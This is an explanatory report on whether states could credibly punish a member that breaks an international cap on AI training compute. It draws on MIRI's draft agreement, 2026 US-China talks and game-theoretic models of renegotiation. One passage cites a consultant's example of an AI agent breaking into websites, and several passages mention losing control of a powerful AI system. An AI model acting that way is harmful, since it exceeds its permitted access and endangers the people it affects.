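# Credibility of sanctions against a state that breaks AI limits

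## What does it mean to threaten a state that breaks AI limits?

An international agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI) would depend in part on what its members did to a member that broke it. Suppose twelve states agree never to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and promise an embargo against any member that does. Two years later, inspectors find that one of the twelve, a major power that trades heavily with all the others, has trained a model with five times the permitted amount. The other eleven must decide whether to impose the embargo. It would shut their exporters out of one of the world's largest markets and raise prices at home, possibly for years, and the model might well still exist at the end. The major power's diplomats privately offer to lock the model away and admit more inspectors if the others let the matter drop.

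Many governments would be tempted to take the deal. But the major power could foresee this before it started training, and if it expected a deal, the promised embargo would give it little reason to hold back.

In this report, AI limits are internationally agreed restrictions on developing advanced AI. A breach is an act by a member state that breaks those limits, and the defector is the state that commits it. The punishers are the states that would have to penalize the defector.

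### What a limit could look like

No international agreement on AI limits exists, so any discussion of breaking one has to rely on a draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose staff think that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, published one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone knows how to build it safely.

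The limits mainly restrict compute, the chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. The draft sorts training runs by size, measured as the total number of arithmetical operations each run takes. MIRI's *Summary* adds a separate ceiling for post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
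| Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor the run |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Post-training with more than 10^23 operations | Ban |
| Owning a cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents | The chips must sit in a monitored facility |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the drafters use as a unit of computing capacity. Sixteen of them cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Their owners would have to move the chips into facilities that inspectors can enter, rather than just register them with an authority.

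These are tight limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, so both already exceeded the cap of 10^24 when the draft came out. The violation in the hypothetical case, at five times the cap, would produce a model roughly the scale of gpt-oss-120B. By 2025, about 30 models had passed 10^25 operations, ten times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but frontier companies would have to stop making bigger ones.

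The cap is low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. Better algorithms also let a developer get more out of the same number of operations, so a cap that is safe one year may be too loose a few years later. For that reason, the agreement would also restrict some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. This greatly widens the range of possible breaches. A government could break the agreement with a giant data centre, an unreported training run of 10^23 operations, or a small team working on a forbidden algorithm in an ordinary office. It is hard to imagine the same punishment fitting all of these, and the office would be much harder to find than the data centre.

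Other governments might well settle on a higher cap, or on a duty to report large training runs with no cap. It would still be difficult to punish violations, though each state would gain less by breaking a looser limit.

### Four kinds of response

The states punishing a breach could resume developing AI themselves. This is in-kind retaliation, in which a state responds to a breach by suspending its own compliance with the same limits, much as a country might raise a tariff because its neighbour raised one. It needs no new law or customs officers, but it restarts the race that the agreement was supposed to stop.

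They could instead impose trade sanctions on the rest of their economic relationship with the state. A sanction is an economic or political penalty on a state, such as a trade ban, a tariff or an asset freeze. The term does not cover sabotage or force. The embargo in the made-up case is an extreme sanction.

Cutting off chips is also a trade measure, but unlike a ban on steel imports, for example, it both hurts the defector and takes away some of the means of continuing the breach. The supply chain makes this possible, at least for now. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes.

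The remaining option is sabotage or force, from a cyber-attack that disables a data centre to an air strike on it. The MIRI draft allows this only in emergencies or once other methods have failed.

MIRI's draft includes nearly all of these measures. It lists trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeals to the United Nations Security Council and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action, alongside milder steps such as extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware. It omits retaliation in kind, perhaps because MIRI expects superintelligence to cause human extinction and so is unlikely to want other states to punish a violation by racing to build it themselves.

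### Deterrence and credible threats

Deterrence means keeping a government from doing something by giving it reason to expect that it would lose more than it gained. It works entirely through that expectation. When it succeeds, nobody has to carry out the punishment or suffer its effects, which is why states like to threaten very large penalties.

But a large penalty deters a government only as far as the government believes it will be imposed. Let *G* be what the government would gain from a breach, *C* what it would lose if punished, and *p* the chance it gives to being punished. If the government simply compares expected gains and losses, deterrence works when *p* × *C* is greater than *G*. A modest punishment can therefore deter better than a severe one if the government thinks it is much more likely. In an invented example, a breach would gain the government 10 units. If its leaders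 see a 5% chance of an embargo that would lose them 100, their expected loss is only 5, and they go ahead. If they instead see an 80% chance of a chip cut-off that would lose them 20, their expected loss is 16, and they hold back.

The chance *p* is the product of two others, the chance that someone detects the breach and the chance that the punishers then act. Credibility concerns the second. A threat is credible if the threatening state would still want to carry it out after the breach. Many states would be able to impose an embargo, and may be sincere when they promise one, but their situation changes once the breach has happened. The embargo can no longer prevent the breach and still costs as much as before, so the punishers need some other reason to impose it.

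The eleven states might go through with the embargo if they expect to live with the agreement for decades, to deter the defector and anyone watching from trying the same thing later. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the same parties face the same kind of choice again and again, and each can base its behaviour on what the others did before. If the states thought they were facing the choice only once, they would lose this reason to impose the embargo. AI is an awkward case because a successful breach might give the defector such an advantage that later rounds hardly resemble the first.

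Deterring a breach also differs from reversing one. Once the major power has trained its model, the eleven might say that the embargo will stay until it destroys the model and surrenders the chips. They would then be asking a government to give up something it already has, publicly and under pressure, whereas before the breach they were asking it to refrain from something it might never have admitted to wanting. They must also convince it that the embargo will end if it complies, since otherwise it has no reason to comply. Inspectors can count the chips that leave a building, but a trained model is a file, and nobody can easily prove that no copy of it remains.

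So a measure that can't undo a violation can still be good at deterring one. Cutting off a state's chips after a training run does nothing about the finished model, but the prospect of losing them may have been a good reason not to start the run. The cut-off may also slow the next run.

### Cheating, leaving and never joining

The defector in the made-up case cheated by breaking the rules while it stayed in the agreement and benefited from the other states' restraint. A state could also reach the same forbidden capability by withdrawing first or by never signing, and the other states could then make somewhat different threats.

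Under the MIRI draft, a member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice. MIRI explains that during those months the coalition may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not retain the capacity to pursue superintelligence, and that the state must cooperate. A government that wanted to leave in order to pursue superintelligence would therefore have little reason to follow this procedure, and might prefer to cheat secretly or leave without notice. Training a forbidden model during the notice period would be a breach like any other.

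A state that never joined has broken no promise, so punishing it is harder to justify, and it has no membership benefits to lose. The drafters still want to reach such states because a pause that leaves them out may not last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, while a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before the next state caught up. They would first offer inducements such as security and access to AI infrastructure, then turn to economic sanctions if those failed. The draft also lets members use the harshest responses against any state, signatory or not, on credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

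Who the offender is may matter more than which of these routes it took. The United States and China together could put enormous pressure on a smaller state. If one of those two breaks the limits, the other is the only country of comparable weight that can punish it, and everyone else has to decide whether to join in against a country they trade with. The draft also relies on these two governments to confirm a violation.

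### Where diplomacy stands

No binding international limits on AI development exist, and none of this is close to becoming law. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal does not yet exist.

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have only recently resumed official talks on AI. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that their previous official dialogue on AI took place in May 2024, and that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one. China's Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September during a round of trade talks (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026), so AI shared an agenda with tariffs from the beginning.

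Some in Washington, including David Sacks, a top AI adviser to Trump, doubted that there was anything to negotiate. Sacks argued that China had already rejected slowing down and that, unlike with the Soviet Union in the Cold War, the United States could not check whether China kept its word. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said on Fox News, as quoted in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). If he is right, the credibility of punishment hardly matters, because the United States would have almost no chance of detecting a violation.

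Scher and colleagues disagree. They consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, frontier development needs thousands of them, and inspectors could have continuing physical access to the sites where the chips run. This seems the better argument for large training runs, and Associated Press reports no technical case from Sacks against it. But it assumes inspectors whom neither country has agreed to admit. It is also weaker for forbidden research, and Scher and colleagues themselves warn that robust monitoring may become impossible if chips spread more widely or the supply chain loosens. The distrust is also mutual. Before the September summit, a Chinese account with links to state media wrote that substantive talks could start only after Washington had shown that safety rules bind its own companies.

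Trump and Xi reached a modest agreement on AI in Washington on 24 September. The White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits (Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence"), a channel for communicating about incidents, and a further exchange by November 2026. The channel would be something like a hotline. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country might be a likely reason to use it, and that both governments would first need rules requiring their companies to report such incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel restricts what AI systems anyone may train, and Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes",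 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

It is not entirely clear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate event. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports a speech earlier that month in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of swapping best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Korea Times had taken the promised exchange to mean Trump and Xi's next meeting, which they held in Shenzhen on 19 November. There Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details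 of what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent said that both leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This was the most specific result of the talks, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from them contains it. The agreement would not limit the training of models in any case.

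Washington had also tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The new measures reach overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Part of the punishment that a future agreement might threaten for a Chinese breach is therefore already in force, even though no agreement exists.

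## Why might the punishers prefer to forgive?

The eleven states that caught the major power breaking the cap had a reason to carry out their embargo, since they expected to live with the agreement for decades. But that long future also gave them a reason to forgive quickly. The agreement does not work while the embargo lasts, and an agreement worth signing before the breach is probably worth restoring after it.

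*Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) analyzes what happens to a threat when the punishers would rather forgive. Earlier theorists had proved that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any cooperative arrangement by threatening to retaliate later. They showed that no single player would gain by backing out of a punishment, but the players might still all prefer to back out together, which diplomats could easily arrange.

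### Punishments that hurt everyone

Farrell and Maskin's main example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. These are their payoffs for one round, with states as the players and the first state's payoff listed first.

| | Second state complies | Second state cheats |
|---|---|---|
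| First state complies | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| First state cheats | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the states play once, both cheat. If they expect to play indefinitely, they could agree to comply until either one cheats, and then both cheat forever. Game theorists call this plan Grim. A state that cheats under Grim gets 3 once and 0 in every later round, instead of 2 in every round, so a patient government would comply.

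Grim's threat also passes the usual test of credibility, subgame perfection, which requires that no single state gain by departing from the plan at any point, including after a breach. Once both states are cheating, a state that went back to compliance alone would get −1 instead of 0.

But after a breach, both states get 0 in every later round, when both could get 2 if they agreed to overlook the breach. Either state could suggest this. Farrell and Maskin think it is inconsistent to believe that the parties can cooperate but would give up cooperation permanently because one of them once cheated. They expect the parties to go back to complying. A state that foresees this can breach to get 3 and then return to 2 a round, so Grim no longer deters it.

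They therefore add a second test. A plan is renegotiation-proof if the parties would never all prefer to cancel a punishment when it falls due. More exactly, a plan has a continuation for each history, which is what the parties would do from then on. One history might be that nobody has cheated, and another that the first state has just done so. A subgame-perfect plan is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for every party than another. Grim fails because its continuation after a clean history gives both states 2 a round, while its continuation after a breach gives both 0.

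The test is weak because the parties might think of a plan that it leaves out. Farrell and Maskin's strong version also compares each continuation with those of every other weakly renegotiation-proof plan, but in some games no plan passes it.

Punishment can pass the weak test if it does not hurt the punisher. In the prisoner's dilemma, the state that cheated can go through a penance phase, in which it complies for a while as the other state cheats. The offender gets −1 a round and accepts this because refusing would only delay its return to the normal payoff of 2. The other state gets 3, more than its normal payoff, so it has no wish to end the punishment early. Farrell and Maskin prove that two patient players can in this way sustain any feasible outcome of the game that leaves both better off than mutual cheating.

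Cooperation is harder to sustain in some two-player games. In general, the players need a punishment that leaves the offender worse off than under the agreement, however it responds, and the other side at least as well off. Farrell and Maskin apply this to two firms that sell the same product and compete on price. A deal to share the monopoly profit survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it. A firm with a smaller share earns so little that its rival could punish it only by cutting prices and giving up some of its own profit. Other lopsided agreements may be harder to enforce for the same reason.

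Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon found a mistake in the general proof thirty years later. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019) gives a counterexample to one step and repairs the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The result for the prisoner's dilemma does not depend on that proof, because the economist Eric van Damme had separately proved that mutual cooperation there is renegotiation-proof.

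### Barrett's model with many states

Farrell and Maskin analyzed only two players. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, applied their weak test to any number of countries. He wanted to explain why some treaties sustain cooperation among nearly every country in the world while others cannot sustain it among even a handful.

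His model has *N* identical states. In each round, every state chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and *z* stands for the number that cooperate. The payoffs are:

- a state that defects gets *bz*
- a state that cooperates gets −*c* + *dz*

Here *c* is the cost to a state of cooperating. Each cooperating state adds *b* to the payoff of a state that defects and *d* to the payoff of a state that cooperates. Barrett assumes that *c* is greater than *d*, so a state that cooperates alone makes a loss. He also assumes that *d* is at least as large as *b*, which allows for cases where cooperation benefits cooperators more than defectors. If nobody cooperates, every state gets 0.

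Two further conditions make this a prisoner's dilemma for many players: a state always gets more by defecting, whatever the others do, and each additional cooperator raises the group's total payoff. The only punishment in the model is to stop cooperating, so it covers in-kind retaliation but not trade sanctions. Barrett had the ozone layer and the climate in mind, and resuming AI development might reward the punishers in ways that resuming pollution would not.

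One of his examples sets *b* and *d* at 3 and *c* at 4. Suppose twelve states have these payoffs. With full cooperation, each gets −4 + 36, or 32 a round. A state that cheats while the other eleven cooperate gets 33, and under Grim it then gets 0 forever. As in the two-state game, no state would return to cooperation alone, since it would get −1. But all twelve, including the eleven that were cheated, would rather have 32 than 0, and they can get it by forgiving.

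Grim fails when states can renegotiate, however patient they are. Barrett assumes that states care almost as much about later rounds as about the present one. Without renegotiation, Grim can often deter a breach with less patience than that. *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements* (Fujita and Takashima, 2016) gives the threshold for two states. When *b* is 3 and *c* is 4, a state must value the next round's payoff at least a third as much as the present one's.

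Under Tit-for-Tat, which looks like a gentler alternative, each of two states does whatever the other did in the previous round. If one state lapses once and then returns to Tit-for-Tat, the two take turns cheating, each retaliating for the other's last retaliation. Fujita and Takashima calculate that very patient states would then average half the payoff of full cooperation. Either state would do better by letting the lapse go unpunished, so Tit-for-Tat is not even subgame-perfect.

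Barrett turns instead to a plan that the game theorist Roger Myerson named Getting-Even. A state following it cooperates unless it has defected less often than at least one other state. If one of the twelve states cheats in the first round, the other eleven defect in the second round while the offender cooperates. Each state has then defected once, so they all cooperate again in the third round. If the offender cheated for twenty rounds, it would have to cooperate for another twenty while the others defected, whereas a state playing Tit-for-Tat would forgive it as soon as it had cooperated once.

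With the same numbers, no single state gains by departing from Getting-Even:

- A state that cheats gets 33 and then −1 in its penance round, a total of 32. It would have got 64 over the two rounds by complying.
- An offender that serves its penance gets −1 and can then expect 32 a round. If it refuses, it gets 0 now and still has the penance ahead of it.
- A punisher that cooperates during the penance round, when it should defect, gets 2 instead of 3. It makes up the loss in the next round but comes out no further ahead.

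The remaining question is whether the punishers would want to call off the penance together. While it lasts, only the offender cooperates, so *z* is 1 and each punisher gets *b*. If they let the breach pass and everyone cooperates, *z* is *N* and each gets −*c* + *dN*. They will therefore carry out the punishment only if

*b* ≥ −*c* + *dN*

which rearranges to

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*) / *d*.

In the twelve-state case, each punisher gets 3 from punishing and 32 from forgiving, so the plan fails. For the plan to work, full cooperation must be worth no more to a punisher than the compliance of one repentant state while the punisher itself does nothing, which is a very demanding condition.

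Barrett gives three numerical examples. His assumptions hold only for some group sizes, which the table also shows.

| *b* | *d* | *c* | Group sizes that fit the assumptions | Largest group that would carry out the punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 or more | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 or 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 or more | 150 |

In the first example, even three states are too many to sustain full cooperation, because each would get 5 from restoring cooperation and only 3 from punishing. In the second, the ceiling is four states, but the model fits only groups of six or seven, so neither group could sustain full cooperation. In the third, the ceiling is 150 states, but with that many, each gains only 1 a round from full cooperation. If 200 states had the same payoffs, each would gain 51 from full cooperation, but the ceiling would still be 150.

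Whenever *b* equals *d*, as in the first and third examples, the ceiling is also the smallest number of states for which full cooperation beats no cooperation. Every member of such a group is indispensable, because if one drops out, the others have nothing to gain by continuing. Larger groups can spare a member, which undermines their threats.

### Why two states can always manage it

A pair of states always passes Barrett's test. He assumes that defecting pays whatever the others do, so it must pay when exactly one other state cooperates. A defector then gets *b*, and if it cooperated too it would get −*c* + 2*d*. Since *b* must be the larger, (*b* + *c*) / *d* must be greater than 2. (The 1998 text prints "less than 2" at this point, which is evidently a slip, as it contradicts both the assumption and the conclusion that Barrett draws.)

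With only two states, punishing is attractive for the same reason as cheating. During the penance, the punisher defects while the other state complies, just as when a state cheats successfully. This no longer holds with three or more states. Among twelve states, a successful cheat benefits from the compliance of eleven others, but a punisher benefits only from the offender's compliance, because the other ten punishers are defecting at the same time and so hurt each other as well as the offender.

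In Barrett's model, having fewer states punish does not raise the ceiling. Barrett tests this in an appendix by letting some of the other states defect while the rest go on cooperating. The states that go on cooperating lose from the punishment and get nothing for it, so they would want to call it off. Even if the punishers could pay them to accept it, the group as a whole would do best with either everyone punishing or no one. Fujita and Takashima describe later models in which only some members punish and full participation becomes possible, but those models make it easier to rule out renegotiation.

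The result also depends on giving each state only two choices. With the payoffs of the first example, a state in the group of twelve gains 1 by cheating, while each punisher gives up 29 to punish it. A much lighter punishment would deter the breach, but it isn't available to states that can only cooperate or defect. Fujita and Takashima report a later model of Barrett's in which states can choose any level of cooperation in between. Its formula gives each of the twelve 24.75 if each does about 77% of what full cooperation requires, compared with 32 under full cooperation. Punishers would reduce their effort only slightly, to 75%, and the offender would have to make the full effort for one round.

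So the original ceiling of two applies to full cooperation, and a larger group can still keep most of the benefit by asking for less. This is encouraging for problems like pollution, where 77% of the effort brings roughly 77% of the benefit. It would be less encouraging for a cap on AI training if the danger began just above the cap.

### When cooperation is worth most

Barrett finds that states are least able to sustain full cooperation where they would gain most from it. The total gain from full cooperation, *N* × (−*c* + *dN*), rises with *d* and falls with *c*. The maximum group size, (*b* + *c*) / *d*, falls with *d* and rises with *c*.

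With twelve states and *b* and *d* both at 1, if cooperation costs 11, each state gains 1 a round from full cooperation, the ceiling is twelve, and the threat of punishment is credible. If the cost falls to 5, each gains 7 and the ceiling drops to six. At a cost of 2, each gains 10 and only three states could sustain cooperation. A lower cost of compliance benefits every member, but it also means that each loses more by suspending the agreement to punish someone.

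The gains here are those that states get beyond what they would achieve separately. Barrett argues that these were small for the ozone layer, even though saving it was hugely valuable. In his view, the benefits of banning the damaging chemicals were so large compared with the cost that every industrial country would have wanted a ban at home whatever others did. In the model's terms, *c* was below *d* for those countries, so they had no dilemma to solve. The harder task was to bring in poorer countries and stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

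Barrett's later article for lawyers, *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), puts the finding more cautiously, as often true. He explains that large gains from cooperation tend to come with strong temptations to let others do the work. Deterring this takes stiff penalties, which hurt the punishers more and so are less credible. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, both the gains from AI limits and the pressure to restore those limits quickly after a breach would be about as large as they could be.

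The finding still rests on a simple model in which all states are identical, though real states differ in size and in what they stand to lose. Barrett stresses that the model leaves out many features of real treaties. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than any particular ceiling.

### Do states keep their promises anyway?

None of this would matter much if governments generally kept to treaties without being threatened. The American lawyers Chayes and Chayes are the best-known defenders of a similar view. Their *On compliance* (1993) attributes most violations to vague treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time it takes to put a promise into effect, with calculated cheating playing a smaller part. In a later book, quoted by Barrett, they write that treaties rarely grant the authority to impose sanctions, and that this authority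 is "rarely used when granted, and likely to be ineffective when used".

They do not claim to have measured how often states comply. In the 1993 article they argue that nobody could verify this empirically for international agreements in general. They treat "states usually comply" and "states break treaties whenever it suits them" as rival assumptions that scholars start from, not findings.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has had little to do with it, but they dispute the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to write, and they often write ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. A country with a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour would have excellent compliance with hardly any police on the roads,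 but that would not justify removing the police if the limit were lowered to 50. When states do break treaties and this selection effect is weaker, Downs and colleagues find that self-interest and enforcement both matter.

This is a strong objection to using the general record as a guide to AI limits. A limit like the one in the MIRI draft would stop companies from doing what several of them already do, at great expense and with the support of their governments. Probably few of the treaties behind the good record required so much. But Downs and colleagues' argument does not prove that threats would work for more demanding treaties. States may avoid such treaties because they know nobody would enforce them.

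The rarity of sanctions fits Barrett's theory quite well, since a credible threat deters the breach and the punishers never have to act on it. He admits that the theory is harder to square with how seldom treaties mention punishment. He then builds a second model, in which every state keeps every promise it makes, to see how much difference it would make if the Chayeses were right.

In this model, states first decide whether to join a treaty. The members then choose together whether to cooperate, while outsiders choose for themselves and so defect. Suppose there are five states, again with *b* and *d* at 3 and *c* at 4. Two members are enough to make cooperation worthwhile, as each gets 2. A third state would get 5 as a member but gets 6 outside, so it stays outside. The result is two members with 2 each and three outsiders with 6 each. No one has broken a promise, but all five states could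 have had 11 each if they had all joined and cooperated.

The two members might threaten to abandon the treaty unless the others join. But if they carried out the threat, each would lose its payoff of 2, which together they would rather keep, so they too are tempted to forgive. When *b* equals *d*, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is the same size as in the repeated game, so perfect honesty does not increase cooperation. When *d* is larger than *b*, the group can be slightly bigger, but Barrett attributes this to the second model having no penance phase.

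He concludes that the two sides were arguing about cheating, which is the easier half of the problem. A member that cheats can do no worse than behave as though it had left, so a punishment credible enough to stop members from leaving will also stop them from cheating. International custom obliges states to observe the treaties they have joined but doesn't oblige them to join, and a member that gives proper notice can usually leave. A state that wants to escape a limit on AI might therefore find it simpler never to accept one, which would leave its reputation for keeping promises unharmed.

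Reputation may still provide some of the deterrence that these models attribute to punishment. Barrett accepts that a government caught breaking a treaty may find it harder to make others later, and that states unaffected by the breach sometimes act against the offender to protect respect for treaties generally. Punishers would then gain something from punishing that his payoffs leave out. The size of that gain probably depends on how much the offender needs new treaties, and the largest powers may be able to do without many of them.

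### How easily could states renegotiate?

The whole argument assumes that after a breach the parties can strike a new bargain without difficulty whenever they would all gain from it. Barrett defends this assumption mainly on the grounds that diplomats meet and talk, and that treaty members do renegotiate. He points out that members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did so several times in about ten years. This evidence is weaker than it looks because those revisions mostly tightened the controls, and states that can agree to do more together may find it harder to agree on a pardon.

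Another case from the same treaty suggests the opposite. When Russia threatened not to comply, the other parties signalled that they would restrict trade with it. Barrett says this threat worked, although it was more implicit than explicit. However, his model of retaliation in kind does not cover trade restrictions.

He also has a theoretical reason for the assumption. Without it, plans like Grim would let any number of patient states cooperate on anything, and the theory could not explain why they so often fail to. Allowing for renegotiation explains these failures, but so might poor monitoring or governments that care little about the distant future. The failures alone therefore do not show that renegotiation is the cause.

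Economists have not settled on a single way to model renegotiation. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* calls this a longstanding challenge, and several of the alternatives that Farrell and Maskin survey allow more threats to remain credible than their own definition does. Their definition requires every party to consent to a new bargain, but once they do, the old plan has no force. Peter DeMarzo instead assumes that the original plan remains a social norm, and that any party can insist on returning to it at any time. In a class of two-player games, patient players can then sustain every outcome that leaves each of them better off than the worst the other could force on it.

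Geir Asheim, another of the economists they discuss, uses a similar norm to show how a pardon could defeat itself. The victim could pretend to forgive, cheat while the offender is complying again, and then demand a return to the original rules. Both sides broke those rules during the pardon, so neither is due any punishment. An offender that foresees this may prefer punishment to a pardon. Few foreign ministries seem likely to rely on this manoeuvre.

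David Pearce's alternative seems more relevant to treaties. When Barrett's punishers consider a pardon, they compare the punishment with full cooperation from then on. But if they pardon the first offender, the next government will expect a pardon too, so full cooperation may not last. To deter that government, they would need a new plan with painful punishments of its own. Pearce asks whether the present punishment is worse than the worst moment of any plan that might replace it. If every workable plan involves something at least as bad, the parties have no reason to abandon the one they have. On this definition, the losses caused by renegotiation approach zero as the players become more patient.

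Which comparison governments would make depends partly on how far ahead they look. A cabinet with an election in six months may well count the restored trade and ignore the next breach. A cabinet that expects a dozen further tests of the agreement has more reason to think as Pearce suggests.

Some experimental evidence also goes against the pessimistic view. Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, had people play a game in which they could cooperate if they shared an understanding that cheating would be punished. Credible threats made before play were the most effective kind of message. Giving the players a chance to renegotiate made them cooperate more, contrary to some of the theory. Laboratory subjects differ from governments and have far less at stake, but the result counts against assuming that talking after a breach must weaken deterrence.

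The requirement of unanimous consent may also make deterrence look stronger than it is. Under that rule, one determined government could block a formal pardon, but it could not make the others keep up an embargo. Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit games with more than two players, because smaller coalitions could strike bargains of their own. The major power in the made-up case could offer favourable terms to only the three or four of the eleven punishers that trade with it most. The rest would then have to decide whether an embargo with those gaps was still worth keeping up.

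## Would other states resume AI development to punish a defector?

In-kind retaliation seems most credible between two great powers, because in Barrett's two-state case the punisher gains from the punishment. If China trained a model above the cap, it might do penance by keeping to the limits for a year or two while the United States trained above them. Most of the eleven punishers in the hypothetical case probably could not join in, because few countries have a frontier AI industry to restart, but one capable rival might be enough to punish the defector.

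All this assumes that the punisher wants to do what the agreement forbids. A country that retaliates by reopening a closed fishing ground gains the fish it catches. A government that accepted AI limits because it thought advanced AI might kill its citizens has less reason to want a year's exemption from those limits.

### Adding to a shared risk

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that resuming development is worth 10 units to the punisher, and that a catastrophe, such as losing control of a powerful AI system, would cost it 1,000. If the defector has already stopped, the punisher gains 10 by retaliating and loses 1,000 times whatever probability of catastrophe its own development adds. It comes out ahead only if

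1,000 × added risk < 10

so the added risk must be below 1 percentage point.

If the defector is still developing AI, the punisher also risks falling behind. Suppose falling behind would mean a loss of 40, which resuming development would avoid entirely. The punisher would then gain 50 by retaliating, so retaliation is worthwhile if it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If the defector's programme already carries a 20% chance of catastrophe and a second programme would raise this to 23%, the punisher would retaliate against a defector that continues but not against one that has stopped.

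The penance phase requires the punisher to develop AI while the offender complies, but that is when the punisher can tolerate the least risk. A defector could therefore finish its training run, stop when inspectors found it, and expect no further punishment. The punisher's threat to resume development would still give the defector a reason to stop, but little reason to avoid a short breach.

The added risk also depends on how much AI development the punisher resumes. Many existing models took more computation to train than the one in the hypothetical case, so a rival could train another model of that size with almost no added danger. The threat would therefore be easy to carry out, but it would hardly hurt the defector. Development on a scale that could seriously hurt the defector is more likely to be the kind that the punisher fears.

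Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, makes a fuller version of this comparison. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower. One of them secretly resumes development and cannot stop again, and the other, if it finds out in time, chooses between restarting and waiting. Restarting pays if

chance of surviving a two-sided race × control regained > extra development cost + extra risk × value of survival

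In Gan's baseline, a country values its survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and it regains half of that control by racing. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if one country develops AI and 40% if both do, and restarting lowers the country's payoff by a further 0.6. If it restarts, it has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe and keeping the regained control, which is worth 2, so its expected gain is 1.2. Its expected loss is 0.8, which is the 0.6 for restarting plus 0.2 for the added risk to its survival. So the country restarts, even though this doubles the chance of catastrophe.

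The result depends heavily on valuing control four times as much as survival, and Gan says no evidence guides the choice of either value. With everything else unchanged, a country that valued survival at more than 3 would rather wait.

The leader would also rather wait if the race were dangerous enough. Gan takes many of the model's inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the resulting simulation, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. With only a 20% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the control regained is worth 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, which is less than the extra cost of development. The leader's threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of pause, when enough safety research has accumulated to make a race more survivable.

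When Gan reduces the danger of full-speed development to 25%, the threat to restart is credible from the first day, but the agreement is worth so little that the two countries would pay for adequate monitoring for only a few days. Barrett found that states have the most trouble sustaining cooperation where it is worth the most. Gan's model has a similar tension, but the cause is different. The danger that makes a pause valuable also makes states afraid to end it.

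How much the risk of resuming development frightens a government depends on how bad it thinks coming second would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a state that considers domination by a rival as bad as losing control of superintelligence. In the paper's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It goes ahead, although human survival is at stake. A government that reasoned this way would readily resume development if a defector continued its own. In the illustrative example, if the loss from falling behind were 1,000 instead of 40, there would be no limit on the added risk a government would accept.

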